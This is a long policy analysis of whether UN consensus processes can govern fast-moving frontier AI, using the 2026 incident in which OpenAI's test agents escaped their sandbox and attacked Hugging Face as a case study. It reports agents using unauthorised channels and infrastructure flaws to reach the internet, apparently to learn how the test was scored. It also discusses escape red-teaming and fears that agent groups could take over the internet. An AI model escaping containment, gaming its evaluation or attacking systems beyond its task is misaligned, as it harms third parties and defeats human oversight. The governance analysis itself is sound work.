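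Critics of METR's chart mostly question what a given time horizon means. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software tasks say little about general intelligence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the artificial tasks and the small, unrepresentative sample of people who were timed. These are good reasons not to treat a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to replace an employee for two days. They are weaker objections to the growth rate, since Witkin accepts that time horizons at 80% success have risen at a similar rate. Naam's objection is more serious for the pace argument because he claims that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

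People who work with AI may also gain less from a better model than its test results suggest. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, so the figure may not hold for other work.

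### Capability, deployment and harm

Diplomats do not need to keep up with every test result, because they can tie a rule to what the best models can do, to how people use them, or to the damage they cause, and these change at different rates.

The pace of capability gains matters most for rules about testing a model before release or protecting it from theft. These rules have to apply before the public can use the model, so states can't wait for adoption figures to set them. The rules also need frequent revision, because a test that was hard when states chose it may soon be too easy.

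How fast AI is deployed depends on what one counts. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Scientific Panel. But the Panel distinguishes access to a tool from its adoption into everyday work, which requires money, skills, good data and changes in how an organisation operates. About a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article on the Mythos result, argues that a new record will not by itself persuade companies to hand over their work. An annual UN meeting may therefore be frequent enough for rules on AI in schools, hospitals or hiring.

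AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. Effects on employment do depend on deployment and take time to measure, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Panel cites relative employment declines of roughly 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Danish data. But a model can cause serious damage even before its developer releases it, as when OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Slow business adoption therefore offers little reassurance about harms of that kind.

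Slower adoption of AI only partly supports the case for slow diplomacy. It gives states more time to regulate ordinary uses of AI, but much less extra time to prevent the misuse of a dangerous capability, because one capable model and one careless or malicious user may be enough to cause harm.

### Why the formula fails over five years

The Global Mechanism's first cycle lasts 60 months and is due to end with the 2031 review conference. Over that period, the formula gives a growth factor of about 380 if the doubling time is seven months, and about 33,000 if it is four months.

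Starting from a 16-hour time horizon, the slower rate leads to tasks of about 6,100 hours, or three working years for one person. The faster rate leads to more than 500,000 hours, or about 260 working years. Shortening the doubling time by three months therefore makes the result 86 times as large. The larger number also has no practical meaning, since METR could not time a person on a task that takes several lifetimes.

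There is no good reason to expect the doubling time to stay constant either. It could shorten if AI speeds up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate by October 2026, mostly because of AI assistance. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when spending does.

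Past data cannot show when a slowdown might come. METR found that an exponential curve fits its early results much better than a straight line. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different predictions of where it will level off. Later tests may also measure different things. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores on benchmarks that do not exist yet.

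Frontier AI progress is difficult to forecast even one year ahead. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 and a high estimate of 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had been measured at around 12 hours. Cotra (2026) did not take that figure literally, but wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

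Over the ten months between two Dialogues, states can reasonably plan for AI to become able to complete tasks several times as long. For 2031, they would do better to prepare for both a marked slowdown and a further acceleration in AI progress, and to decide in advance what evidence would justify changing a rule before the review.

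## How quickly different bodies responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Doubling times indicate how much AI may change between two UN meetings, but not how institutions behave when something goes wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack offers a rough test of institutional behaviour because companies, outside evaluators, governments and UN bodies could all react to it.

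### How the test agents got out

OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on several models to evaluate their hacking skills, and relied on the test environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access, which let them reach other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. METR later counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. To METR, the main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

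Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company attributed the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

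A second company, Anthropic, soon reported something similar, disclosing on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

### Days from disclosure to response

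The table counts days from Hugging Face's announcement. A "commitment" here is a promise that nobody can enforce in court.

| Date | Days | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 4 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | Internal analysis |
| 20–21 July | 4–5 | States discuss cyber threats at the Global Mechanism's plenary | Statements about AI threats in general |
| 21 July | 5 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role | Statement |
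| 5 August | 20 | OpenAI presents a timeline at the Black Hat security conference | Analysis |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Analysis, with commitments by OpenAI |
| 21 September | 67 | The UN Scientific Panel publishes a brief on the incident | Analysis |
| 23 September | 69 | Heads of AI companies brief the Security Council | Statement |
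| 25 September | 71 | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Commitment |
| 29 September | 75 | Six technology companies and President Trump sign a White House accord on AI safety | Commitment |
| 7 December | 144 | The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to start their meetings | Discussion, with topics still open in July |
| May 2027 | 289 or more | The second Global Dialogue is due to take place | Discussion |

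None of these responses is binding. OpenAI took the quickest practical steps, as it could contain its own agents without anyone else's agreement, and it later paused some of its training.

### What a count from 16 July leaves out

Counting from 16 July is fair to governments, which could not respond to an attack they had not heard of, but it is generous to OpenAI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports, based on OpenAI's own findings, that the behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

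If "more than two months" means that the behaviour first appeared no later than 11 May, at least 66 days passed before Hugging Face's announcement. The UN Scientific Panel published its brief 67 days after that. So about half of the time between the first warning signs and the UN's analysis had passed before any UN body could have known there was something to analyse. A faster UN would not have shortened this first period, because that would have required OpenAI to recognise the signs and report them to somebody outside the company.

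Outside investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis appeared four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. That was quick for work of this length, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes for the two months in which the behaviour developed.

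### Why so much happened in September

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief 26 days after those reports. That is a fairer measure of its speed than 67 days, because detailed evidence was scarce before the reports. The Panel could move quickly because the Assembly had already authorised it to publish thematic briefs, and no state has to approve its findings. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version, published as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly's High-Level Week.

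The Assembly holds that week every September. If the attack had happened in October, the Panel might have had less reason to publish an unedited text, and leaders would have had to wait another eleven months for such a gathering. The gap between mid-July and the September dates is therefore partly due to the UN's fixed calendar.

This is most obvious with the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed it on 23 September, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). Its members could have called such a briefing at short notice in July. The 69 days reflect when the subject reached the Council, during a busy diplomatic week, and are very little evidence of how fast the Council can meet.

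The agreement on a US-China channel followed a summit between the two presidents, so its timing may partly reflect the summit's schedule. It is hard to know how much the attack on Hugging Face contributed to either the channel or the White House accord. Both concern AI risks more broadly, and by late September other incidents and OpenAI's warnings about its newest model had given governments further reasons to act.

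An early response may also achieve less than a late one. Companies could sign a voluntary accord after 75 days and go on testing their agents as before. A duty to report escapes from test environments might take two years to negotiate and still reveal the next warning signs in time. Judging the September commitments would require knowing what the companies did differently afterward, which the dates alone do not show.

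### The cyber forum that was already in session

The Global Mechanism's first plenary opened in New York on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack, so it did not have to wait for a meeting. States discussed existing and potential cyber threats for part of that afternoon and the next morning. According to UN transcripts, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore spoke about threats on the first day, and the United States, China, Russia, Japan, France, Germany and South Korea did so on the second. None of these speakers mentioned Hugging Face or OpenAI.

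States at the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security did discuss frontier AI. South Korea argued that new models had transformed the threat landscape since states agreed on the OEWG's final report a year earlier. China's representative said the danger from AI, once theoretical, was now real, and suggested global standards for testing large models. France worried about a divide between countries that can independently assess the risks of these models and countries that cannot. Türkiye came closest to addressing the agent incidents by proposing, among other things, a structured way for states to share information about incidents involving AI. Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, delivered on 22 July, called the rapid growth in AI capabilities a major topic of the session.

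Timing probably explains some of the silence. Hugging Face made its announcement only four days before the plenary opened, and OpenAI did not acknowledge its role until the plenary's second day. Many delegates had presumably finished their statements before either announcement. A delegation may still have raised the attack later in the week.

A long series of prepared statements gives every state a turn but leaves almost no room to examine what went wrong in a particular case. With 75 minutes left on the first afternoon, 40 delegations had asked to speak about threats. The chair put a clock on the screen and asked for shorter statements, but 29 delegations were still waiting when time ran out. The next morning she closed the list of speakers because it kept growing. Egypt made a related point when it asked the thematic groups to work through real cases with experts instead of repeating the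 plenary.

It is also unclear which forum is responsible for such incidents. Estonia told the plenary that the Mechanism should address AI's effect on cyber threats but should not negotiate rules on AI governance, which other forums were discussing. New Zealand and Switzerland also warned against duplicating that work. This division is sensible in principle but worked awkwardly in July 2026, because the Global Dialogue on AI governance had closed on 7 July, four days before the attack began, and does not meet again until May 2027. An attack by one company's test agents on another company is both a cyber incident and an AI safety failure, so each forum can reasonably regard it as partly the other's responsibility.

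### Who could have told states about the attack

Companies, and later the researchers they invited in, held most of the information about the attack. Chile observed at the plenary that evidence about new threats very often lies outside governments. The Mechanism's procedures delay such evidence from reaching delegates. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, the chair reminded delegates that organisations wanting to attend the July plenary had to apply between 7 and 30 April, and that states could object until 20 May. An unaccredited security firm or research group therefore could not apply in response to an attack in July.

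Eight states had objected to applicants. According to the United Nations transcript of the session for non-governmental groups, a speaker for youth organisations said the objections affected more than 60 applicants and complained that the states had given no reasons. The chair had consulted the objecting states, but none of those applicants was admitted. UNODA notes that outside organisations may still submit written contributions for the Mechanism's website, and accreditation, once granted, lasts for a five-year cycle. Estonia and Latvia also held a briefing on frontier AI and cyber threats with Oxford Information Labs on 22 July, alongside the official programme.

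### What December can and cannot deliver

The thematic groups' meeting on 7 December belongs in the table only with a caveat. States had already noted its dates in March, so it is not a reaction to the attack, and the attack may not come up. In July delegations had not yet agreed what the group on policy questions should discuss. South Korea and Germany favoured ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure, South Africa wanted AI-driven threats among the priorities, and Italy suggested the links between AI and cyber security. China objected to letting the chair pick the topics that seemed to have the most support, because it thought this would turn consensus into a kind of vote.

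States also disagreed about how to choose experts. The chair had proposed a pool of experts that the groups could draw from. China wanted states to settle the topics first and then choose experts to fit them, which would leave little time to find people who could explain an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The groups cannot make a decision when they meet in December, because only the plenary can formally adopt their recommendations. Their meetings are informal, which New Zealand defended as the best setting for detailed talks on new subjects. States had not agreed on how recommendations should pass to the plenary, so Brazil and Kiribati both asked for a clear procedure. Under the regular schedule, the earliest the Mechanism can adopt any text on attacks of this kind is at its 2027 plenary.

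## The argument that the mismatch is fatal, premise by premise

AI agents will probably be more capable by the time the Global Mechanism can adopt a text on attacks like the one on Hugging Face. This difference in speed does not by itself show that the UN cannot govern frontier AI at all. That conclusion also depends on several claims about AI and about institutions, and it is easy to confuse three separate problems when arguing for it.

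### Pacing, control and evidence

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, link the term to a 2011 work by Marchant and colleagues. *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman's (2026) review of a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives an example from shipping. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so although lawmakers know what a crewless ship is, they have to amend the law before one can operate.

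David Collingridge described a different problem, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but it is hard to know then what needs changing. Later the risks are clearer, but the technology is harder to change because people and businesses have come to depend on it. Social media is an example. Chesterman mentions the worldwide struggle to deal with its harms after two decades of inaction, by which time the platforms had become part of daily life.

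The evidence dilemma is that by the time evidence is good enough to justify a rule, it may be too late for the rule to help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this a central theme and gives an example. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Conclusive evidence might have come only from an attack. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

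If governments could pass laws overnight, the pacing problem would largely disappear, but governments would still not know whether a given model could help a novice build a weapon. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because businesses would keep building their work around existing models while governments studied the effects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. At present, however, developers decide which test results most governments see, few organisations have paid for realistic tests, and developers cannot monitor models that users have downloaded.

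### The argument in six premises

The case that the difference in pace is fatal can be set out as follows:

1. The capabilities that matter change greatly within one negotiating cycle.
2. An agreement is useful only if it keeps up with those capabilities.
3. States cannot speed up UN processes or update agreements between negotiations.
4. No other body can act in the interval.
5. Nobody can later repair the harm done in the interval.
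6. The pace of AI development is not itself open to decision.

If all six are true, UN processes that work by consensus cannot usefully govern frontier AI.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that UN agreements will be too outdated to be much use. That would be a serious defect, but not a fatal one if national regulators could make up for it or states could correct the problems afterwards. Premises 4 and 5 rule out those possibilities. Premise 6 rules out the remaining one, that developers or governments slow AI down until diplomacy can keep up. Rejecting any one premise therefore leaves a weaker claim.

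| If this premise fails | This weaker conclusion survives |
|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities change greatly within a cycle | UN rules on AI may come late, as they did on cyber security, but they will still fit the technology |
| 2. Agreements must keep up to be useful | The UN cannot regulate technical detail, but it can agree on standards of conduct that outlast particular models |
| 3. UN processes cannot be faster or more flexible | Present procedures are too slow, and states should change them |
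| 4. No other body can act in the interval | The UN cannot respond first, but it can extend to all states what faster bodies begin |
| 5. Harm in the interval is irreparable | Slow agreement allows avoidable harm, but a late rule is still worth having |
| 6. The pace is not open to decision | The mismatch lasts only while governments and companies choose not to slow development |

A premise can also be true of only some capabilities or harms. The conclusion then applies only where all six premises are true, which may be a small part of what states want to govern.

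Premises 1, 5 and 6 mostly concern the technology and the people who build it. The following sections examine premises 2, 3 and 4, which concern the design of rules and institutions.

### Premise 1: do capabilities change enough within one cycle?

If recent doubling times held, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the first Global Dialogue and the second. Whether this growth matters to a rule depends on what the rule covers. A regulator may face several new issues if a model starts to act without supervision, but may face none if it only completes longer programming tasks.

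Changes of that second kind have happened in less than one five-year cycle of the Global Mechanism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Three years later, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells such models, so he has an interest in describing them as powerful. But outside investigators examined the attack, and nobody disputes that it happened.

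Coding has changed as quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

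Progress has been slower in other areas. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. States may therefore have more time to agree on rules for household robots than for AI hacking.

Premise 1 is also partly a forecast. The evidence so far supports it well for software, mathematics and cyber security, but it could still prove false if a lack of data or energy slows AI progress, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible by 2030.

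### Premise 5: which harms are beyond repair?

Many harms from AI are permanent for the people who suffer them. The UN Scientific Panel mentions deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs whether or not those beliefs were accurate. A rule adopted two years later cannot help those victims, but it can still protect other users. The mismatch is fatal only if the damage is so great, or so hard to reverse, that little is left for a later rule to protect.

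Few risks meet that standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says AI companies' special safety frameworks are most valuable for risks where the potential harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible way for it to happen, and the model adds to the danger from existing tools. The effects of these risks could also be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. An engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a highly capable AI system could fit this description. Fraud, biased hiring and job losses can do great damage, but governments can usually still act after they have seen it.

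The attack on Hugging Face was recoverable. Amodei accepts that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

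That period runs from March to September 2027, counted from Amodei's September essay, and the second Global Dialogue falls in May. If the forecast is right, the UN's main AI meeting could come after the damage had begun. But even a loss of that size would not necessarily make premise 5 true, since states could still agree on rules to prevent a repetition. The premise would be true if nobody could remove the botnet, or if the damage kept growing as AI became more powerful, which Amodei also fears. His forecast is one executive's judgement, and the evidence from July shows only that the agents would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack.

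The release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is harder to classify. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and retrain it for malicious purposes. The UN Scientific Panel puts the developer's ability to limit misuse at "almost none". A rule on publication that arrives a year late can restrict the next release but not recall the existing copies. Publication is therefore irreversible, even if the resulting harm turns out to be small.

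Recoverable harm may even help states agree. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis: the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also notes that swift action is sometimes possible, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. On this view, a serious but limited AI disaster could produce an agreement that years of meetings had not. Relying on this would be reckless, because nobody can control how large the disaster would be.

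So premise 5 is false for most of the harms on the UN's agenda but true for a small class of catastrophic ones, whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. Protection against catastrophic harms has to be in place before they happen, and it would be unwise to delay it until 193 states reach consensus. This is a strong reason to have other safeguards, but a much weaker reason to give up on UN rules for the remaining harms.

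### Premise 6: can anyone decide to slow AI down?

People decide how fast AI develops. In 2025 the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models, according to the UN Scientific Panel, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Chesterman makes the same point about frontier AI, where a few firms choose what to build and how quickly.

But those firms compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down. But a company gains by racing if its rivals slow down, and falls behind if it slows down while they race. Each one therefore keeps going unless it can trust an agreement that binds the others.

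In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi endorses the request and stresses that it is about preparing to coordinate later and does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories also said that the world does not yet have these tools, which gives premise 6 some support.

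Others had already proposed ways to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes in which developers halt work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The schemes range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. The Future of Life Institute went further in an open letter, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety.

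In September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for slower progress, an unusual request from the head of a leading developer. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents might do. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

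Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about accidents like the one in July, which happened during a company's own tests.

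Political leaders were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump signed the voluntary White House accord later that month, which suggests that he objects more to slower development than to safety measures. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on chip exports to China.

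Companies have nevertheless slowed some of their work, both voluntarily and under government pressure.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks | US export controls |
| OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Not stated | US officials' findings about its capabilities |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October 2026 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
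| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve its successors | 14 days after training | A first step towards a speed limit |

Fortune reports both of the delays that involved the US government. They affected release, so they did not necessarily slow development inside the companies.

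OpenAI's pause in training was short but useful. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and that they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

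No particular incident prompted Anthropic to act. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after his September essay.

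These delays are small compared with what diplomacy would need. Suppose states wanted the length of tasks that AI can complete to no more than double in the ten months between the first two Global Dialogues. The doubling time, now four to seven months, would have to rise to ten. Every leading developer would have to cut its rate of progress by 30% to 60% and sustain the cut. A six-week delay at one company falls far short of that, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

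A law could bind all the developers in one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Critics quoted there consider this too weak, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Punto Informatico thinks the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

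Governments could also limit the danger without setting a speed for AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether companies stay below it. This would let safe work continue. But the assessors would have to estimate very small probabilities of events that have never happened, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the scheme would take time to prepare and might be hard to carry out competently.

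Premise 6 is false as stated, because companies have slowed their own work and governments have delayed releases. A narrower version is still true, since nobody has yet set the pace for all frontier developers at once. A slowdown that depended on a new UN agreement would hardly help, because it would come as late as the rules it was meant to make time for. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could achieve most of the effect, since almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. For now, each government has reasons to fear that the other would gain from it.

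### When acting quickly makes things worse

A rule can also come too early. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work. Chesterman gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, an early attempt to regulate computer crime. Read literally, it allowed people to be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites from an office computer. Chesterman also cites the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the United States fell behind in the field. That case is less relevant to the evidence dilemma, because much of the dispute was moral and better data might not have settled it.

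Amodei makes a similar objection to 2023 proposals to pause AI. He thinks a pause then made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but a pause might still have given governments time to build expertise and agree on procedures, neither of which required a more dangerous model.

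More rules do not necessarily mean better protection, either. Dickinson notes in *AI explained*, a UN News article on the Panel's report, that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist and that their real effects are rarely tested.

Consensus makes early mistakes harder to correct. If states need consensus to adopt a rule, they usually also need it to repeal the rule, so one government that benefits from a bad provision can keep it in place. A bad voluntary norm does limited damage because states can ignore it, but a detailed treaty could bind them to a mistaken test or threshold for years.

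How much this should worry states depends on the harm. They can often wait for better evidence if the harm is recoverable. But when a harm could be catastrophic, proof may come only after it has happened, and a rule that turns out to be unnecessary is usually the smaller loss. States can reduce that loss by giving an early rule an expiry date, so that a bad rule lapses unless there is consensus to renew it.

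## Whether consensus or lack of will causes the delay

Contrary to the third premise of that argument, states can speed up UN processes. They have done so at least twice, each time after a disaster, and in neither case did a majority overrule a minority.

### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident without a vote. It obliges a government to warn others at once if an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

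The shock brought governments to Vienna, but it does not explain how experts drafted the text in under four weeks, between 21 July and 15 August. They could start from voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which the IAEA had issued in January 1985. The great powers also wanted an agreement. The leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, called for a convention in early May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system nine days later.

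The subject was also narrow. The convention covers what a government must report but not how it must run its reactors, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety itself until June 1994. The same accident therefore led to two treaties in the same agency's field, one in five months and the other in eight years, which suggests that the narrow subject explains much of the first treaty's speed. A duty to report escaped AI agents would be similarly narrow, while limits on what companies may train would be more like the treaty on reactor safety.

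### Seventeen days after 11 September

The Security Council's fifteen members unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States. It required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and, within 90 days, report to a new committee.

Here, too, the drafters had existing text to work from. The United States wrote the draft, and many of its financial provisions came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. In one evening, the Council imposed duties on all states that almost none had accepted by ratifying the treaty. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution, but both were fighting groups they called terrorists and had their own reasons to agree.

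The subject was broad, but the Council moved quickly by leaving out the hardest question, which is what counts as terrorism. States in the General Assembly have been negotiating a comprehensive treaty on terrorism since 2000 and still disagree about the definition. Because the Council did not define terrorism, governments could apply the new duties to almost any opponent they chose to call a terrorist.

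### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, have been much slower. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts. This group was open to all parties, unlike the cyber groups of the same name.

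That group could not agree on a report in 2021 (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, 2021). The parties then told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

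Russia also used the rules to obstruct the meetings themselves. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so they met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

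The experts did reach consensus on a set of elements on 4 September 2026, and their chair presented it to the committee preparing the next review conference (transcript in United Nations, 2026). Consensus came only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

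### The night of 20 November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with those elements. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and that by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

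The treaty's supporters then gave way step by step. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate", the verb from 2021, and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

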